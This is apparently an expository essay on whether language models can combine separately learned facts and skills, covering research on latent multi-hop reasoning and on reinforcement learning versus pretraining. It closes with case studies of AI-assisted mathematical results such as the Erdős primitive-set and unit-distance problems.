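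How a model learned and used the second fact can't fully explain why it fails to combine the two. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 only the first fact. The model already knew the second from its original training, where facts about programming languages had surely served many purposes, yet it scored only 20%. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) attributes this to how fine-tuning stores the first fact.

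Suppose a model learns by fine-tuning that a woman has become a citizen of Japan. It can repeat the fact, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it often names the head of state of her old country or answers "Japan". To answer correctly, the model must first identify the country and then recall its head of state. To find out where in the model the second step picks up the country, Shi recorded the model's internal state as it read a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and inserted that state into a two-step question at the words that describe the country. In two models, inserting it in the early-to-middle layers gave 60% to 90% of the accuracy that came from naming the country outright. Inserting it in the late layers failed because the second step had already started without it.

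Ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes what happens near the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the second hop reads the bridge until about layer 24. The state at that layer was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterward. When Shi replaced only the state at the bridge with the right one, accuracy rose from 0.21–0.28 to about 0.55. The model could therefore perform the second hop, but fine-tuning had not given it the right state to start from.

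Shi's remedy adds a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d)-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the model's state at layer $t$ after a description such as "the woman's country of citizenship", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state after it reads "Japan". Minimizing this term makes the two states similar. Another term keeps the model's facts about other people's countries unchanged. The table shows the share of correct answers on questions where the new fact is an intermediate step.

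| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning exercises | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| The model's own older knowledge | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| New fact stored as the model reads it | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The third row gives the original model's accuracy on the same chains with the facts it already knew. New facts stored in the right form combine more often than those known facts, while practice at reasoning barely helps. On Balesni and colleagues' benchmark with one new fact, the method raised Llama 3's score from 0.17 to 0.49, compared with 0.67 when the bridge is named.

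This is strong evidence that these models can reason in two steps without writing them out, and that the form of the stored fact hinders this. But every bridge in Shi's tests was something the model had already learned, such as a country, so it had a well-developed internal state to copy. A model that has seen Hay in only two documents may have no such state. The added term is also a deliberate intervention, so Shi's result shows what a model could do with two authors' facts, not what it does after only reading them.

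Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, reached a similar diagnosis a few months earlier. They suggest that models memorize new facts but may fail to route them to the layers that compute with them. They report that aligning the middle layers with later ones nearly doubles multi-hop accuracy on Qwen. In Shi's tests, this remedy did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

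Facts from a model's original training may differ in the same way. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which the model can use to make further inferences, from "inert" facts, which it can only repeat. A fact's linear readability in the model's internal state before fine-tuning was a better predictor of these inferences than recall was.

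### Changing the documents or the architecture

If facts combine more easily when they share a document, trainers could place related documents side by side. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Wikipedia articles and questions that each require several of them. On one benchmark, Llama 3.2-3B answered 56.7% of the questions correctly after training on one article at a time, and up to about 68% when each training sequence held a few related articles. The gain depended on letting the model refer back to one article while predicting the next, and on regrouping the articles in every round of training. Groups of ten helped less.

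This agrees with the same-document result of Balesni and colleagues, but the models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so it is not evidence that they can combine facts without writing them out first. Part of the gain came from better recall, since with pairs of articles the share of correctly titled articles whose content was wrong fell from 31% to 14%. The researchers also used the benchmark's own lists to decide which articles belonged together, so somebody had already noticed the connection. That step is missing when two authors have never heard of each other.

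The looped transformer uses the same layers for both passes, so the second hop can use every fact the model has learned, whatever role that fact played in training. But its success depends on the training data. Zhang and Chen's looped model correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions whose bridge had never been a bridge in training. Its training data had about two combined sentences for each fact, compared with about seven in the August study.

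They then built a model that feeds the bridge into the second pass as if it were a word in the text. Two of its three versions answered almost all the questions when trained to predict only the final answers. But language models are trained to predict every word, and when these two versions were trained that way, one failed completely. The other reached an average peak of 78% and then usually declined, even though it still recalled both facts. In this artificial language at least, training on prediction not only fails to reward joining facts, as Kokotajlo had argued, but can also erode the ability after the model has learned it.

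### Familiar bridges and larger models

The third row of Shi's table may overstate how well the models combine facts they already knew, because a model can learn the answer to a two-hop question from a single document that joins the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed this kind of shortcut. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together. They then tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions.

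The result depended heavily on the bridge. Among questions whose single facts they knew, the best models answered about 80% without writing out their reasoning when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% or 6% when it was a year, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born?" The 80% figure comes from at most 166 questions, because the filter removed most country questions. A possible reason for the gap is that texts often link a country to its capital, anthem or leader, but far less often link a year to a prize winner.

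Increasing model size helps less than one might expect. Karmim and colleagues found the same failure at 124 million and 774 million parameters, and GPT-4o did no better than smaller models on Balesni's pairs of new facts. In preliminary tests by Abreu and colleagues, larger models did only a little better than smaller ones. Yang and colleagues found that models became only marginally better with scale at combining familiar facts without writing out their reasoning. In Shi's table, doubling the size of Qwen2.5 raised accuracy in every row but left the gap in accuracy between new and old knowledge almost unchanged.

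Models can have difficulty combining facts even when the facts are in the prompt. The latest part of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asks about one of those statements. Random guessing scores 33%. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The largest current models are much more capable, but their makers do not disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether these models are combining facts or recalling a memorized answer.

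### Writing the bridge down

Written reasoning avoids most of these difficulties. Once a model has written "Russ is married to Hay", it reads "Hay" as an ordinary word, just as it did when it learned facts about Hay. It then only has to recall a single fact, where Hay was born.

Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the steps turns skill generalization into skill selection. The author of one document could have said whom Russ married, and the author of the other could have said where Hay was born. The model answers each step as the person who knew that fact would, so it never has to answer a question that was beyond everyone in its training data. Neither author could have given the final answer, so a model that reaches it in two written steps meets the definition of transcendence, as does one that answers without writing out the steps.

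Writing out the intermediate steps also reduces how much a model has to learn. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured how many facts models of different sizes can hold. Their results suggest that to answer two-hop questions without a chain of thought, a model must learn each fact twice, presumably once for each position in the chain, rather than only once.

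The gap between silent and written reasoning widens with longer chains. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025), small models learned to join up to four facts silently, but they needed exponentially more training data as the number of hops grew, and proportionally more layers. A model that writes out each step can use all its layers again for the next one. If it recalls each fact correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step chain about 74% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that written reasoning also worked much more evenly than silent reasoning across types of bridge, and improved more with model size.

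However, a model needs some cue to mention the bridge in its chain of thought. "Where was Russ's spouse born?" makes naming the spouse an obvious first step, but a question about preventing migraines contains no similar cue for magnesium. Training can make useful steps more likely, either because authors often write out their reasoning or because later reinforcement learning rewards steps that lead to a correct answer.

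## Does prediction do the combining, or later reinforcement learning?

Today's strongest models first learn to predict text, then train by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A finished model's abilities therefore don't show what prediction alone achieved. One hypothesis is that the base model, which is the model after the first stage, already has the combined skill but uses it only occasionally, and reinforcement learning makes it reliable. The other is that prediction supplies separate skills and reinforcement learning builds combinations that the base model lacked.

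Reinforcement learning matters under both hypotheses, because a model transcends its demonstrators only if its average reward is higher than each of theirs. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has an average reward of 0.01 on it, far below the 0.5 of a person who solves it half the time.

### What reinforcement learning can reward

In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem. An attempt earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then weights each attempt by its advantage,

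$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so the successful attempts become more probable and the others less so. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The method can directly reward only solutions that the model already writes occasionally, which seems to favor the first hypothesis. But practice on shorter problems can also make longer solutions more likely. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the solution about 35% of the time. Whether that is a new ability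 or an old one made reliable depends partly on how we define a new ability, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model needs.

### Base models that catch up

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it solves that problem at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

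Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Training raised the average score almost elevenfold, but the base model overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts because the base model can still solve every problem.

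Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and problems with images. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them. On the Minerva benchmark, which includes many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

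The team also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. These looked about as likely as the base model's own more typical solutions, though this check covered only two problems. The team separately tested a model trained to imitate solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above the base model's throughout. So supervised learning can extend what a model can solve if the text contains better reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that human text would have been enough.

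Some later evidence for the crossover is much weaker. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its small replication decisive, but pass@64 in that replication fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem out of 30.

### Lucky answers and longer training

With many attempts, a model can also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva.

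Lucky answers can't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read their base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. But the stricter count shows that ordinary pass@k can overstate what a base model can do on hard problems with short answers.

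Others replied that the training had been too short or had used the wrong problems. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argue that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, and takes this as evidence that training added abilities the base model lacked. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that. In the table above, the trained model does better with one attempt than the base model does with ten, although it solves no problem that the base model cannot.

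### Teaching functions first and combinations second

This question is hard to settle with released models because their training text is mostly undisclosed. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a task that avoids this problem. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One function removes repeated neighboring letters, so "hello" becomes "helo". Another reverses the string, so applying it to "helo" gives "oleh".

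The first stage taught Llama 3.1 8B the individual functions. The model solved problems with the definitions provided, and the team kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions and trained the model to predict the solutions without them. The model therefore had to remember what each function name meant. Training a model on its own successful attempts is called rejection fine-tuning.

In the second stage, one copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another, with a reward only for the correct final string. A second copy trained on the same problems with rejection fine-tuning, and a third trained with reinforcement learning on single functions only. The test problems combined functions that were absent from the second stage.

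| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%. With five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the earlier result came largely from testing on problems that base models could already solve.

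The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Practice on nested string functions raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%, provided the model already knew the basics of the game. The model seems to have learned a general habit of working through a problem's parts, more than it memorized particular pairs.

However, reinforcement learning may have restored a skill that the model had lost instead of building a new one. Llama had surely seen nested functions in ordinary code during pretraining. The first stage then used about 116,000 solutions with a single function each, which may have trained it to handle only one. Before the second stage, more than half of its responses to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for example by working out only one function.

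The poor result of rejection fine-tuning is also weak evidence about prediction in general, since that copy learned only from its own few successes. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised model on better examples. They generated worked solutions to tasks that mix insertions into and deletions from a data structure, such as a list. The model did well on problems of the size it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones, more than it did with reinforcement learning. Prediction can therefore teach combinations, at least within the range of its examples.

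In both studies, practice on single skills was not enough to teach models to combine them. He and colleagues found that, in three families of models, reinforcement learning on single operations barely helped with sequences of them, whereas practice on sequences usually helped with single operations too. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after practice, yet struggled with problems that needed both. Practice on problems that require combining skills can produce large gains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the first one's answer. With this practice, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

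### A model whose pretraining is fully known

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, raise the same objection to Yuan's design, that a large pretrained model may already contain the patterns in question. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols and rules for replacing short strings with single symbols. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" contracts to "a" in two steps. The pretraining text contained random sequences of single steps, including the reverse expansions, but never a shortcut.

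The model then had to contract long strings to one symbol within 256 tokens. Solving harder problems one step at a time would exceed that limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" directly. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Most of the shortcuts it used late in training were ones it had found earlier.

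Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. The reward checked only the format and the last symbol, so an attempt could contain a false step and still succeed. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a certain step occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages shows that GRPO changes the step's probability in proportion to

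$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If a false shortcut occurs in 1 of 4 successes and 6 of 12 failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is −0.25, and the model learns to avoid it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including the one that contains the false shortcut.

But pretraining still mattered. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining text, the shortcuts never became common. A control text with more contractions but no long runs did not help. Apparently, reinforcement learning could compress steps only after the base model had been trained on them in sequence.

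The team repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with logic circuits. It first taught the model to simplify a circuit one element at a time. Reinforcement learning then let the model solve 27 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts at the easiest level that required shortcuts, and 4 of 40 at the hardest level. The starting model rarely solved any of these in 1,024 attempts.

This is the best evidence for the second hypothesis, but the new combinations are modest. They compress steps the model could already take one by one, and the barrier was a limit on length. All the text also came from one program, so there were no separate specialists to combine.

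### Selecting between two methods

An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) comes closer to having specialists. It trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles with relabeled numbers. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The worked solutions went either forward through the operations, which suits the first kind of puzzle, or backward, which suits the second. One version of the model was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and a third on both, assigned at random. The table shows accuracy on longer puzzles.

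| Methods in the worked solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The third model resembles one trained to imitate two specialists who write equally often about every subject. As the earlier proof about mixtures would suggest, it initially performed worse than the better specialist. After training with a reward for right answers, it used each method where that method worked and far outperformed both. This is skill selection, but the reward showed which method to use where, which the model would otherwise have had to learn from the subjects each specialist chose to write about. Much of the gain came from choosing the right method, and the rest came from carrying it out more reliably. The researchers saw no new method appear.

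They also tested chains of three to five puzzles. Reinforcement learning helped only if the worked solutions had included some chains of two, which seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan's starting model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so there were successes to reward. A model that goes straight from single puzzles to chains of three may have almost no successes to reward. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use a computer's command line, also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model selects and combines its skills. Of 60 basic skills, those that were rare beforehand tended to stay rare.

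### How much the first stage must supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied both stages in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, and their results fit most of the findings above. They pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

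On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised the score for one attempt but not for 128 attempts (pass@128), as in the study by Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 too. The base model could sometimes solve problems of that length, which the paper calls the edge of its competence. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well.

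A second experiment varied how often the pretraining text contained simple problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting when these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the text. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining text contained no long problems in that setting.

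### What a clean test would hold fixed

These results make it doubtful that the same stage always does the combining. A clean test would train at least four models of the same size, two on text that includes combined skills and two on text that includes only the separate skills, and then apply reinforcement learning to one model in each pair. If training on the combined text is enough for a model to solve new combinations, prediction did the combining. If reinforcement learning is enough without that text, reinforcement learning did it. If only the model with both succeeds, the combining can't be attributed to either stage alone.

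A fifth model should train on correct worked solutions to the same practice problems the others get in reinforcement learning, with as much computing time. Otherwise, a difference in results could be due to the amount of practice rather than the training method. All the models need the same length limit and the same number of attempts, preferably at least 1,000, and someone has to check their reasoning as well as their answers.

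The starting point has to be the same too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model and raised its scores on grade-school mathematics, whether it had 1 attempt per problem or 32. When the same model went through supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning only made it more consistent. Comparing only the last two versions of a model can therefore miss what an earlier stage added or removed.

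A test of combining expertise should also draw the separate skills from different authors. Half of the simulated authors could know one set of string functions and half the other, with every test problem requiring both. None of these experiments did this. Outsiders usually can't run such a test on the strongest commercial models because they have no access to the base model.

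## Have language models combined scattered human knowledge into new results?

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes small blood vessels, usually in the fingers, tighten in the cold. He drew it entirely from other people's articles. One set of 25 argued that fish oil causes certain changes in the blood, and another set of 34 discussed how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. No citations linked the two sets, and nobody had published the conclusion before. Swanson called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge".

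A trial soon supported the hypothesis. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil capsules. They concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the tightening, as Swanson reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). The trial was small and its conclusion cautious, but it shows that reading alone had produced an idea worth testing. Swanson also proposed the link between magnesium and migraines that Patel later used as an example.

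Here, a join is a new result that makes an unpublished connection between parts that are all published. Swanson's join is structured like a two-hop question that nobody had asked, with the changes in the blood as the bridge. To count an AI result as a join, one has to identify the published parts, check that nobody had connected them before, and show that the model made the connection.

### Answers that were already in print

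Many of the AI cases come from problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of them before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. GPT-5 found papers that already contained answers to ten problems listed there as "open", which meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

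None of these ten was a join, because the complete answers were already in print. Finding such an answer adds nothing to what people had proved, but it can take some skill, because a reader has to see that two differently worded questions are the same. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Google's Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that solved another Erdős problem, though the paper's author hadn't realized it.

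It is hard to be sure that an answer is new. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model on its own. Within hours, another user found a solution in a paper Erdős had published in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Since people who study these problems as a hobby or a profession could miss that solution, any claim that a connection is new is provisional.

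### A standard formula that nobody had tried

In April 2026, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro another problem from the list, number 1196, in a single prompt. Price has no advanced training in mathematics and did not know the problem's history. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Mathematicians give each set $A$ a score:

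$$f(A)=\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\log a}.$$

In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member of the set is large, the score can exceed 1 only slightly, and that this excess shrinks to zero as the numbers grow. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved the best earlier bound, about 1.399.

Imagine a random path that starts at 1 and multiplies by some number at each step, such as 1, 3, 12, 24. Every number on the path divides all the later ones, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once. If the path passes through the number $n$ with probability $h(n)$, it follows that

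$$\sum_{a\in A}h(a)\le 1,$$

because the left side is the average number of members of $A$ on the path. To prove the conjecture, one needs a path for which $h(n)$ is very close to $1/(n\log n)$ when $n$ is large.

Research on primitive sets since 1935 had in effect used one particular path. Read downward, it always removes the largest prime factor, so it goes from 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. It passes through some numbers about 1.78 times too rarely, which gives a bound of 1.78 where the conjecture requires 1. The new proof led to a path that chooses the factor at random. From $n$, it divides by $q$ with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$, where $\Lambda(q)$ is $\log p$ if $q$ is a power of a prime $p$ and zero otherwise. These probabilities add up to 1 because of a standard identity in number theory:

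$$\sum_{q\mid n}\Lambda(q)=\log n.$$

From 12, the path divides by 3 with probability 44%, and by 2 or by 4 with probability 28% each. Run in reverse, from 1 upward, the path passes through each large $n$ with almost exactly the required probability, and the conjecture follows.

Both parts of the combination were old, but Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) write in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that researchers seem to have overlooked it since Erdős's 1935 paper. Terence Tao, a coauthor, said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Everyone who worked on the problem had begun with the same standard steps.

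The model made this connection without human guidance, but Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor", and an expert had to work out what it meant. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Tao notes that the AI-assisted proofs did not use quite the same framework of random paths. The method was also useful for other problems. A similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved a second conjecture from 1966, and people working with the model found a short proof of a result that was the subject of Lichtman's doctoral thesis.

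This does join two pieces of knowledge, but it is a weak example of combining what different people know, because specialists in primitive sets surely knew the identity, which is standard in the study of prime numbers. They knew both parts and didn't connect them, much like Alexander's English speakers who know "happen" and "perhaps" without noticing the common root.

### Unit distances

The counterexample that OpenAI announced in May 2026 depended more on expertise from separate fields. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found a slightly better arrangement and conjectured that nobody could improve on it much.

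The improvement comes from shrinking the grid by the right amount. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. Counting all signs and orders, 16 grid points therefore lie at distance $\sqrt{65}$ from any given point. If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$, each point away from the edge has 16 neighbors at distance 1 instead of 4. Replacing 65 with $65\times 17=1105$ gives 32 neighbors. Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number again, but the primes get larger and so does the grid needed to make use of them. The total number of pairs grows only as

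$$n^{1+C/\log\log n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this happens in every arrangement.

The counterexample keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. Grid points correspond to Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. OpenAI (2026) explains that the model replaced them with more complicated number systems, called number fields, that have richer symmetries. The size of a number field is its degree, which is 2 for the field containing the Gaussian integers. In a suitable field of degree $2f$, a single ordinary prime splits into $f$ pairs of factors, and each pair offers a separate choice when one builds a difference of length 1. The number of neighbors per point can therefore grow at least as fast as $c^f$ for some $c>1$, while the number of points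 grows no faster than $B^f$ for some constant $B$. If $n=B^f$, then

$$c^f=n^{\delta},\qquad \delta=\frac{\log c}{\log B}.$$

This exponent stays the same as $f$ increases, so the number of pairs grows at least roughly as $n^{1+\delta}$, which contradicts the conjecture. The construction starts with points in a high-dimensional space and projects them onto the plane.

For this to work, the fields have to grow without becoming too irregular, or $c$ would fall below 1. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that endless sequences of such fields exist. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a simplified version of the proof and trace its ingredients:

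| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Treating grid points as numbers and counting differences of length 1 | Erdős's construction of 1946 |
| Endless towers of fields that stay regular enough | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Making chosen primes split at every level of a tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, among others |
| Producing special numbers by sorting products of prime factors into classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh |
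| Letting the degree grow without limit in this problem | New |

Even the last ingredient had precedents, since researchers had used such towers to design codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. But those problems are inherently high-dimensional, whereas this one is about points in a plane. In the simplest version, the $\delta$ in the exponent is around $6\times10^{-38}$, and the mathematician Will Sawin later raised it to 0.014.

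### Why people had not found it

Noga Alon, who has worked on Erdős's problems for decades, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. But Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, two of the number theorists who commented on the proof, had never heard of the problem. As in Swanson's case, the people who knew the problem best were mostly not the people who knew the tools best.

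Sawin explains why even somebody with both kinds of knowledge might have stopped early. The obvious generalization is to pick one richer number field and use more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's original bound for every field, so there is no sign that the choice of field matters or that a sequence of larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited size. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but found this intimidating because so many quantities would change at once. Most other people had tried to prove the conjecture because Erdős believed it.

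Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time on it as they spent studying the AI's solution. Nobody can test that now, and people tend to overestimate how easily they would have found an answer they have already seen. If Wood is right, the experts already had enough knowledge between them but lacked a reason to combine it. A model trained on both literatures can combine them without anyone bringing the experts together.

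The model's written reasoning gives some idea of how it made the connection, although outside experts saw only an edited version. The model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. It noted that the best arrangements might be algebraic but of enormous degree, which could be a source of counterexamples, and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar reports that it went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. So the model combined the ideas largely in writing, which models have done much better than combining facts silently. The question was about points in the plane and did not mention number fields, so the model also had to think of them itself.

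Timothy Gowers proposes measuring the size of such a leap roughly by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. An expert could instead try every possible hint of $k$ bits, so Gowers suggests a total effort of about $2^k+t$, where $t$ is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hint. "Look for a counterexample" would be a one-bit hint, though a surprising one in this case. A later hint would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture, a proof that used several unexpected ideas.

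This helps explain why mathematicians described the same result so differently. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", while Shankar credited it with "original ingenious ideas". Combining familiar ideas can still be ingenious, and it can lead to further results. Within weeks, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

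### Results from October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, produced by another internal model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines several of them in detail.

One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver near the edge of the region where they might lie. The new paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, but it also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after certain multiples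 are removed, so the result came only partly from combining existing knowledge. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also getting the full hypothesis.

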